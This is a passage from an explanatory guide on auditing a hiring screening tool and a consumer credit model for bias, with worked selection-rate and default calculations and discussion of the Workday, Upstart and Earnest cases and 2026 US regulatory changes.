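The compliance officer starts by watching a recruiter put a test application through the system. She notes every point where an applicant could drop out, because there are usually more of these than the recruiting team thinks. A question about weekend work may reject people before the tool scores them. Recruiters may also sort applicants by score and stop after the first 50 files, which effectively rejects everyone else without recording a decision.

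Labels can hide rejections too. Workday, a large American vendor, sells a feature that compares applicants' skills with the job posting. According to a court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a discrimination lawsuit against the company, employers see a result of "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". An auditor who counts only the first four would miss anyone whose application stays at "pending" until the job is filled.

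Another Workday feature, called Fetch, suggests past applicants to recruiters. People it doesn't suggest never hear about the job, so they don't appear in any list of rejections. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday says in its court filings that each customer switches these features on and configures them. The compliance officer therefore also asks who chose the settings at her own company. Her company's tool scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the head of recruiting set the pass mark at 60, but nobody wrote down why.

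### Getting the records

Next she needs one row for every application, exported directly from the system and not from a spreadsheet the recruiting team has tidied. Each row should give the job, the date, the score, the pass mark on that day, every change of status, and the recruiter's decision and reason. It should also show whether anyone edited the application and scored it again, as the loan officers did with their customers' debts. Applicants' sex, race and age are often stored in a separate file that recruiters can't open, so someone outside the team has to join that file to the export.

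She asks the vendor for:

- the information the tool uses and the outcome it was trained to predict
- a dated list of versions, so that she doesn't mix results from before and after an update
- its bias tests, with the number of people in each group and the number whose group was unknown
- a test account in which she can change one detail of an application and score it again

The vendor may well refuse to hand over its bias tests. In May 2026, the court in the Workday case ruled that the company could withhold its bias tests from the people suing it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice, and because the company had not submitted it to a regulator. Workday kept the privilege even though it had told the public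 that it tests for bias. A customer can therefore have no right to see the results of tests that a vendor has publicized, unless its contract provides one.

In the same ruling, the court found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. An employer can usually get its own records, so the compliance officer can calculate the tool's pass rates even if the vendor refuses to share anything else.

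Maatman and colleagues conclude that companies should run bias tests under the direction of lawyers. But Workday kept its privilege partly because it said the tests were for legal advice and not for business use. An audit meant to change how recruiters use a tool is clearly for business use. An overseer from Legal should decide which kind of audit she is doing before she starts, and tell the recruiters, who may otherwise assume that what they tell her is confidential.

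### Selection rates and chance

In the first quarter, 1,000 applicants to the call centre gave their sex. The tool passed 180 of the 600 men and 102 of the 400 women, so the selection rates were 30% and 25.5%, and the impact ratio was 0.85.

That is above the 0.80 threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can lose a case with a ratio of 0.85 or win one with 0.75.

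The compliance officer also has to ask whether chance could explain the gap. Overall, 28.2% of these applicants passed. If every man and woman had the same 28.2% chance, the two rates would still differ a little from quarter to quarter. The usual test divides the actual gap by the typical size of such accidental gaps:

z = (0.300 − 0.255) / √(0.282 × 0.718 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.045 / 0.029 ≈ 1.5

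Auditors conventionally treat a gap as statistically significant when z is about 2 or more. At a z of 1.5, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

This doesn't show that the tool is fair, because the figures are consistent with women being anywhere from one percentage point ahead to ten points behind. If the next quarter's numbers were the same, z for the two quarters combined would be 2.2, and the gap would be significant even though the tool had not changed. She should keep each quarter's figures and test the running total as well.

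### Applicants who did not give their sex

Another 200 applicants left the question about sex blank, and the tool passed 40 of them. The ratio of 0.85 ignores these people, who could change it a great deal:

| Assumption about the 200 | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 180 of 600 (30.0%) | 102 of 400 (25.5%) | 0.85 |
| The 40 who passed were men, the other 160 women | 220 of 640 (34.4%) | 102 of 560 (18.2%) | 0.53 |
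| The 40 who passed were women, the other 160 men | 180 of 760 (23.7%) | 142 of 440 (32.3%) | 0.73, with men behind |
| 120 men and 80 women, who passed at the same rate | 204 of 720 (28.3%) | 118 of 480 (24.6%) | 0.87 |

The two middle rows are limits, and neither is realistic. It is more useful to work out how many of the 40 who passed would have to be men for the ratio to fall below 0.80. If 120 of the 200 are men, the same share as among the other applicants, the answer is at least 31. The tool would then have passed 26% of these men and only 11% of the women, a far wider gap than among the people whose sex she knows. But if half of the 200 are women, 25 men would be enough, with pass rates of 25% and 15%. That is not far-fetched, so she can't dismiss the missing answers.

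Only 20% of the people who left the question blank passed, compared with 28.2% of everyone else, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 2.4). Perhaps many of them applied through a job board whose form skips several questions, and the tool marks down incomplete applications. That would be a fault worth fixing whether or not it affects women more.

She should ask the recruiting team which route each of the 200 took and what else they left blank. She should also write to all 200, explain why she is asking, and invite them to give their sex in a reply that no recruiter will see. Guessing from first names is quicker but fails for many names, so it should serve only as a rough check.

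At this stage, she recommends letting the retailer keep using the tool, because chance could explain the ratio of 0.85, which makes it a poor basis for a hold. She also recommends adding "prefer not to say" to the form, so that a blank means the applicant never saw the question or skipped it. She should recalculate the ratio within 30 days and, until then, report the result as unresolved rather than as a pass.

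### What the recruiters did next

These figures describe only the tool's results, some of which the recruiters then overrode. Suppose they invited 42 of the 420 men it had failed and 15 of the 298 women. They also turned away 18 of the 180 men it had passed and 20 of the 102 women. That leaves 204 men (34%) and 97 women (24.3%) with interviews. The impact ratio is 0.71 and z is 3.3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand quarters.

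An auditor who tested only the software would have missed this. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, too, people who rejected much of an AI system's biased advice still discriminated. The call centre's result does not prove that its recruiters are biased, since they may have been filling night shifts for which more men had volunteered. It also leaves out the 200 applicants of unknown sex. But the recruiting team still needs to explain the result, even though the tool's own ratio needed no explanation.

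The compliance officer can read all 95 overrides. She sorts them by recruiter, because one person may account for most of the gap. She then compares each typed reason with the applicant's file. If a recruiter wrote "not enough experience" about a woman with four years in a call centre, the reason is false or the recruiter did not read the file. She also checks whether recruiters used a reason such as "wouldn't fit the team" mostly for women.

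### Reading rejected applications

Reading files is a good way to find the causes of bias, although measuring bias this way is slow. The tool failed 878 of the 1,200 applicants. The compliance officer draws 60 of their files at random, mixes in 20 from applicants who passed, and hides the names, scores and results. A manager who knows the job but isn't hiring for it then marks each applicant as qualified or not.

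Suppose three of the 60 turn out to be qualified. That suggests the tool wrongly failed about 44 applicants in all, although with so small a sample the true number could be from about 10 to 120. Sixty files are also too few to compare men with women. Still, all three applicants had dealt with customers at a hotel desk. The job posting accepts such experience, but the tool apparently looks for the words "call centre".

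She can check this guess with a test account. She copies one of the applications, changes "answered guests' questions" to "answered customers' calls", and scores it again. If the score rises from 52 to 68, she has found a reason the tool failed this person. She can then search the full log for other hotel workers and see whether most of them are women.

She should also check whether the system penalizes signs of illness or disability. One of the people suing Workday alleges that screening tools can detect medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, and mark applicants down for them. In June 2026 the judge allowed this claim to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Employers seldom know which applicants are disabled, so few could test for this statistically. Reading files and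 changing single details is often the only check available.

### Writing up the findings

The compliance officer ends with three findings of very different strength, and her report should keep them apart:

| Finding | Evidence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' overrides widen the gap between men and women | Ratio of 0.71 after overrides, z of 3.3 | Reopen the 38 applications that passed the tool but not the recruiters; from now on, a second recruiter must agree to any such rejection |
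| The tool undervalues experience outside call centres | Three of 60 sampled files, and a higher score after a change of wording | Have the vendor correct the tool; until then, recruiters read failed applications that mention work with customers |
| The tool's effect on women is unresolved | Ratio of 0.85, which 200 unknown answers could take below 0.80 | Contact the 200, change the form and recalculate within 30 days |

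Requiring a second recruiter places a hold on one part of the process, and the evidence is strong enough to justify it. Each finding then goes through the usual reply and escalation. The second finding also requires a named person at the retailer to pursue the vendor, which has many customers and may be slow to act for this one.

Managers will probably ask the auditor for a single verdict, and she should decline to give one. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found an audit whose red, yellow and green dashboard showed every result as green, even though the audit had used no data from real applicants.

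### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers in the city from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The details are in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

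The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The summary must state how many people were left out because their group was unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied and may keep using the tool.

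The definition of independence excludes auditors who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor at any time during the audit, or who have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The retailer's compliance officer therefore can't do this audit, even if she works separately from the recruiting team. The employer still hires the outside auditor, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

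An in-house overseer can do more than the law requires of an outside auditor. She can examine age, analyze each job separately, and use the pass mark that recruiters apply. She can study overrides, find out why the tool screens out qualified people, and check for changes three months later. She can also check the outside auditor's work by asking how much of the data came from her own company, since the rule lets an auditor pool records from several employers.

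### How the law has worked

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between the law's start and November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although nearly all use software to track applicants.

The others didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite, is named for the resulting problem that an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has decided the law doesn't apply to it.

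The published audits had serious weaknesses. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores will show little difference between groups whatever the tool does. Several employers that used the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits that seemed to draw on the same analysis, so readers could not tell how each company's own applicants had fared.

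Missing data were the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each impact ratio could be if all the missing applicants belonged to one group. For the retailer, this method adds all 200 to the women and leaves the men's rate at 30%. The women's ratio would then be between 0.57, if none of the 200 had passed, and 1.68, if all of them had. This differs from the table above because public summaries need not say how many of the missing applicants passed. If all the missing applicants in each audit belonged to one group, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely, and when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

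The measure for scoring tools is also poorly suited to how employers use them. Suppose half of 600 men and half of 400 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.38, which a correct audit under the law would not show.

Auditors did disclose some unfavourable results, since 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.80. But many audits compare a dozen or more groups, and some low ratios will come from chance alone.

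*Auditing Work* (2024) helps explain these weaknesses, drawing on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The paper concludes that the law relied too heavily on publicity to make employers behave better. The interviews took place in the second half of 2023, the law's first six months, when everyone was still learning, but later evidence is consistent with these findings.

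In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

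Some of the 17 possible violations concerned the auditor's independence, the only matter on which the law is stricter than any of the rules for banks. The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations before receiving complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect firmer enforcement, but their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and benefits when employers worry about them. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the Comptroller's report, rather than a new rule or penalty, as the main development under the law.

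### Federal guidelines and the Workday case

The federal basis for these calculations has weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to withdraw its part of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November that would take effect in January 2027. On 8 December the agency also voted to stop requiring companies to report the make-up of their workforce (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). New York's rule takes its sex and race categories from that report, so the city may have to write its own categories.

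Recruiting teams still have reason to calculate the impact ratio because, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Applicants can sue over it without the EEOC's help.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He is Black, over 40 and disabled, and says employers using Workday's tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, in some cases within hours. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In June 2026 she held that, under California law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable.

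In September the plaintiffs suing Workday asked to represent applicants across the country, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

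Workday's main defence is that its customers decide whom to reject. If the court agrees, employers will find it harder to blame the vendor. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warns that employers answer for their vendors' mistakes. Workday also argues that the records in the case contain no ages, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. Some employers have told the plaintiffs to get applicant data from Workday, but the court says Workday does not control that data. An overseer can settle these questions for her own company by recording which features were on, when they were turned on, and whom they scored. Any employer that used one of the disputed features should keep those records at least until the case is over.

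## Auditing a credit model

A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, so its overseer can check a credit model's predictions more directly than most employers can check a hiring tool's. Suppose 20,000 people applied to a lender for consumer loans in 2025, 4,000 of them from a minority group, and a machine-learning model approved 10,000 of the applications. In January 2027, when the newest of those loans is a year old, a risk analyst audits the model. He did not help build it, and his pay does not depend on lending. A compliance officer, who could also have led the audit, advises him on fair-lending law.

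Two American cases show what such checks can find. The law firm Relman Colfax spent three years as an outside monitor testing the model that Upstart, an online platform, uses to decide on loans funded by banks and investors. The monitorship ended in a dispute with the company, which the firm describes in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). In the other case, the student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies the state's allegations.

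### Design and data

The analyst first asks what the model predicts. The model estimates the chance that a borrower will fall 90 days behind within a year, so it does not cover people who first fall behind in the second year of a three-year loan. He then asks which loans it was trained on. If they all date from years of low unemployment, nobody knows how it will perform in a recession.

He also checks whether the model learned from repayments or from people's past decisions. The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that the company designed one model at least partly to replicate the decisions of an earlier lending process. Staff had picked the variables for that process without firm procedures for judging whether they predicted default. A model built this way can match its training data perfectly while repeating all the mistakes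 of the earlier process.

Next, the auditor reads the list of variables. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The rate measures whether other people who went to the same college defaulted, and an applicant can do nothing to improve it.

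A variable can also be a close proxy, meaning it helps the model solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic such as race. Length of credit history, for example, partly measures age. Lenders often limit the problem by treating all histories of ten years or more alike, so the model can't distinguish a borrower of 45 from one of 70. Relman Colfax found no sign that any single variable in Upstart's model was a close proxy for race, sex or age. But a machine-learning model combines variables, and Relman Colfax's method could not show whether some combination worked as a proxy.

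### Predicted and actual defaults

The analyst then sorts the 10,000 loans by the risk the model assigned to them and counts how many borrowers defaulted:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1%) | 5,000 | 50 | 48 |
| Medium (3%) | 3,000 | 90 | 87 |
| High (6%) | 2,000 | 120 | 165 |
| All | 10,000 | 260 | 300 |

All the excess defaults are in the high-risk loans. The model underestimated defaults there by 45, and chance would seldom add more than about 20. A weaker economy should have raised defaults among all three kinds of borrower, so something is wrong with the high-risk loans in particular. An auditor who saw only the totals might conclude instead that the model was slightly too optimistic, perhaps because the economy weakened.

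He makes the same comparison for each group of applicants. If the model predicts that 5% of minority borrowers will default but only 3% do, it overestimates their risk and is probably turning away others who would have repaid. That also costs the lender money, so the lending unit has its own reason to fix the model.

This check is slow, so the lender may have replaced the model by the time the results are in. While waiting for them, the analyst can watch for borrowers who miss one of their first three payments, and for changes in who applies. A model trained on salaried employees may do badly once the lender starts advertising to delivery drivers.

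### Comparison with a simpler model

The Federal Reserve and OCC accept in their 2026 guidance that, for some models, comparison with another model is more practical than examining the underlying theory. The analyst builds a simple scorecard that adds up points for ten facts, such as income and missed payments, and runs all 20,000 applications through it, approving the same number as the credit model.

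Suppose the model and the scorecard disagree about 1,200 applicants, and the model approved 600 whom the scorecard would have rejected. If only 20 of those 600 defaulted, the model identified good borrowers that the scorecard missed. If 60 defaulted, the lender has adopted a system that few people can explain and gained no benefit from it, at least for these applicants.

The scorecard would have approved the other 600, whom the model rejected. The analyst can't say which decision was right, because these applicants never got a loan.

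### Applicants with no repayment record

This gap affects nearly every check. The next version of the model also learns only from approved loans, so if the current one rejects good borrowers, the next can repeat the error. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes this limit in Upstart's data and adds that it is very difficult to simulate how rejected applicants would have performed.

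The most reliable remedy is for the lender to approve some of these people at random. Suppose it lends to 300 of the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off. The model predicted 27 defaults, but 15 occur. The model seems to overestimate risk in this range, since chance would not easily explain so large a difference. At $6,000 each, the 15 defaults cost $90,000, before counting the interest from the other 285 borrowers. A default also hurts the borrower, so the lender should keep these loans small and stay close to the cut-off.

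If managers refuse to run such a trial, the analyst can buy credit records and see whether rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This costs less but makes rejected applicants look more reliable than they are, because it covers only those whom another lender approved. Statisticians can instead use data on similar approved applicants to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, but this assumes that the two groups really are alike, which is uncertain.

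### Overrides and repeated entries

Loan officers at this lender can approve an applicant whom the model rejected if they record a reason. They did so 150 times in 2025. Six of these borrowers (4%) defaulted, compared with about 8% of the riskiest borrowers whom the model approved. The numbers are small, but the officers may know something that the model doesn't take into account.

The minority group made up 24% of the people the model rejected but received only 10 of the 150 overrides, when a proportional share would have been 36. The analyst should not recommend a ban on overrides, since the officers seem to pick good borrowers. He could recommend that a second officer review every application just below the cut-off, so that a second chance no longer depends on who asks for one. He should also read the files of applicants the model approved but an officer refused, because there will be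 no repayment record to show whether the officer was right.

An auditor cannot do this work without records. At Earnest, written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that in practice, until 2018, underwriters (the staff who decide on loans) could override the model on both approval and price, and had no set way to record overrides. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter might give a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, for example. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

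The analyst also needs every version of each application, because loan officers paid by volume have been known to change the figures until the software approves the loan. Here the earlier versions explain the excess defaults. Of the 2,000 high-risk loans, 400 passed only on the third attempt or later, and 64 of those borrowers (16%) defaulted. Among the other 1,600, the default rate was 6.3%, close to the model's prediction of 6%.

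So the model was about right when the data was accurate. Retraining it would raise the estimated risk of every applicant in this range, including those whose figures were true. The finding concerns the lending unit, and the analyst should check the 400 applications against payslips and bank statements before he accuses anyone.

### The reasons given to rejected applicants

US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. A wrong reason can do harm, because someone told that their debts are too high may spend a year paying them off and then be rejected again for something else.

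At Earnest, staff who turned down an application chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, the menu sometimes left out education variables that the models used, so staff picked another reason. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons. When the software failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the model had rejected the applicant without being able to see inside the model.

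The analyst can start by comparing the menu with the list of variables. He then draws 100 rejection letters at random and tests the main reason in each. If the reason is high debt, he lowers the debt to the level of a typical approved applicant and scores the application again. If the score hardly changes, the reason is probably false. Before he decides, he should also try changing debt and income together, because the model may raise the score for low debt only when the applicant has a steady income.

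### Differences between groups

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for consumer loans about their race. Auditors therefore estimate it from surnames and addresses, which works better for some groups than for others. Relman Colfax left Native American applicants out of its analysis because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

In this audit, the model approved 8,403 of the 16,000 majority applicants (52.5%) and 1,597 of the 4,000 minority applicants (39.9%). The impact ratio is 0.76, and with this many applicants, chance can't explain the gap. At Upstart, the monitor investigated any ratio below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the 0.80 common in hiring.

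The analyst should report the ratio without first adjusting for income and credit history. The lending unit will object that the groups differ in both, which may well explain the gap. Relman Colfax measured Upstart's disparities without such adjustments, reasoning that even a legitimate criterion may have a replacement that predicts default about as well and excludes fewer people. The firm also stressed that such a gap, which it commonly finds in credit models, does not by itself show a violation.

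Interest rates need a separate check, because a lender can approve two groups equally often and still charge one of them more. The monitor divided the difference between the groups' average rates by the standard deviation, which measures how widely rates vary among all borrowers, and investigated further if the result exceeded 0.30. If minority borrowers pay 13.0% on average, majority borrowers pay 12.1%, and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, the result is 0.23, which is below the threshold.

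Equal approval rates can mislead too. If the lender's advertising never reached poorer neighbourhoods, the minority applicants it attracted may be unusually well off.

### US fair-lending law in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Federal agencies long applied it to disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. Under that approach, a lender whose model disadvantaged a group had to show a legitimate business need for it, and could still break the law if a less discriminatory model would have met that need. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required Upstart to test its model for adverse impact and to research less discriminatory alternatives.

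The agency has since reversed its position. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule issued on 22 April 2026, removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the official notice (CFPB, 2026). It also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes.

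The analyst's other legal checks still apply. A lender may not use race or a close proxy for it in a model, and must give rejected applicants accurate reasons. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law.

The new rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over it on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), published by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In a 2026 note to clients, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, a firm that advises lenders, also thought it unclear whether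 courts would accept the agency's reading.

States have their own laws. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule. The mortgage industry is asking a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest under a state consumer protection law. Part of that case relied on the older reading of ECOA, so a similar case would be harder to bring today, but the state also alleged that the conduct was unfair in itself.

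Lenders can now also face investigation for trying to help minority borrowers. The federal housing department is investigating Wells Fargo's programmes to expand home ownership among households of colour, and several states have defended the programmes (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*, 2026). Measuring differences between groups is still sensible, because a gap can reveal a model that misjudges good borrowers. But a lender should take legal advice before using those measurements to choose a model.

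### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An impact ratio of 0.76 is a reason to find out whether another model would do the job with less harm. The developers drop some variables, change the model's settings, retrain it, and record the accuracy and impact ratio of each version. They may produce hundreds of versions, most of them useless. None of them uses race as an input, and all apply the same rules to everyone. Suppose the best one compares with the current model as follows:

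| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants approved | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Minority applicants approved | 39.9% | 43.4% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Default rate | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Defaults in 10,000 loans | 300 | 310 |
| Loss at $6,000 per default | $1,800,000 | $1,860,000 |

The change leads to 10 more defaults, which cost $60,000. About 140 more minority applicants get a loan, so the cost is roughly $430 per additional minority applicant. Because the lender makes the same number of loans, about 140 fewer majority applicants get one, and the analyst's report should include that figure too.

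The alternative's 3.1% default rate is less certain than the current model's 3.0%, because the alternative would approve some people whom the current model rejected, and the lender has no repayment record for them. A trial on a tenth of new applications would produce about 1,000 loans in a year. That is too few to distinguish a default rate of 3.1% from 3.0%, but enough to notice if the true rate were 5%.

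The analyst should also check that the alternative does not create a new problem for women or older applicants, or predict less accurately for them. Relman Colfax set similar conditions at Upstart.

The lender's risk committee, or a senior executive whose bonus does not depend on loan volume, should make the decision. The head of lending should argue for the current model but not have the final say, and Legal should advise on the risks of either choice. The analyst may recommend that the lender search for alternatives, adopt this one, or try it out, but should not choose the model, because he will have to audit it next year. If the committee keeps the current model to save $60,000, it should put that reason in writing.

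### The dispute over Upstart's model

The monitor of Upstart's credit model made a recommendation, but the company disagreed with it. In 2020 a student borrowers' group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, objected that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges. Under an agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Relman Colfax became a "neutral, independent, third-party monitor". It was to test whether the model had an adverse impact and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative could predict equally well.

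Black applicants had an impact ratio below 0.90, so the firm searched for alternatives. It measured their accuracy in points on Upstart's own error scale, which is confidential, and in 2022 it concentrated on two of them:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | 0.90 or above for every group tested |
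| Loans taken up | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have raised its immediate income at the expense of the banks and investors. The profit estimates assume that the existing model was right about who would default, which the monitor knew was untrue. The monitor preferred Model 2, which was as good as the existing model at identifying likely defaulters. Model 4 wrongly labelled fewer good borrowers as risky but missed more defaulters.

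The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should give up. The monitor reasoned that any model's accuracy varies a little with the data. It calculated that Upstart's average error could easily vary by 10 points in either direction, and proposed accepting any alternative model within that range. Upstart compared its model with the alternative on the same data, which cancels out much of the chance variation, and objected to an alternative that was measurably less accurate. It argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because investors would otherwise put their money elsewhere.

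The monitor and Upstart could both be right, as the example of the invented lender shows. With 10,000 loans and a 3% risk of default, the lender would expect 300 defaults, but chance often moves the total by 17 in either direction. A total of 310 would be unremarkable for the current model, so the alternative passes by the monitor's reasoning. But as Upstart would point out, the alternative is less accurate if it does slightly worse every time the lender tests both models on the same applicants.

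Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but it does not show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor was right that this is the more important question. Developers tune the existing model to score well on one measure, so an alternative will usually score a little lower on it. A lender that insists on an equal score will rarely adopt an alternative, and the monitor warned that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

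The monitor's own limit has a weakness, though, because the range narrows as the lender tests on more data. The firm acknowledged that with Upstart's larger number of test samples, the limit would be closer to 5 points than 10, and Model 2 would only just have passed. Its evidence that small differences fade in practice is also weak. In one test, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. However, the firm had used data from those later years to decide which variables to drop.

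A lender can avoid much of this argument by setting the limit in money before anyone has seen the alternatives. The risk committee might agree, for instance, to accept a model that costs up to $100,000 more per 10,000 loans. The limit should be consistent with what the lender tolerates elsewhere. If managers don't rebuild a model until its accuracy has fallen by 5%, they can't easily call a 2% drop unacceptable when the purpose is fairness.

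Upstart never had to decide on Model 2, because it had already updated its model by the time the monitor finished. It adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a test for disparities before every update. It also developed its own technique for finding alternatives. Upstart says the technique can reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this. Upstart planned to use it mainly when an impact ratio falls below 0.80, citing costs. The monitor wanted it used below 0.90 but could only recommend this. The engagement ended in March 2024 with the main question unresolved.

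### The governance that Massachusetts required of Earnest

Earnest had less choice, because its settlement is binding. The company must set up an internal "algorithmic oversight team" with a chairperson who is responsible for its work, and let any employee report concerns about bias to the team without repercussions. It must test its models for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff. It may no longer use a college's default rate or rank as an input, or automatically reject non-citizens who lack a green card.

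The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest also requires the company to keep, for each application, the data that went into the model, the prediction, a record of how staff used it, the decision, the price and the repayment history. Earnest must document each decision and keep that documentation for four years. These are most of the records that the analyst needed for his checks, although the settlement does not expressly require Earnest to keep earlier versions of an application.

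One of Earnest's existing rules required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending policy. The state alleges that the officer never received any. If so, an audit of the policy alone would have missed the problem, which an auditor could have discovered in a day by asking to see the last five certifications.

The settlement is weaker on independence. The oversight team need not be separate from the people who build or use the models, so an executive paid on loan volume could chair it. Earnest may also conduct the first review of its own compliance, with or without outside help. It must report to the state on that review, and then once a year for three years. The Attorney General can request the raw data behind the reports.

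## Checking whether the overseer is effective

Massachusetts will get yearly reports on Earnest's models, and many boards receive similar reports from their own overseers. Such a report can easily show that the overseer completed her training and carried out four audits, but it is harder for readers to tell whether she would notice a bad model and whether anyone would then fix it.

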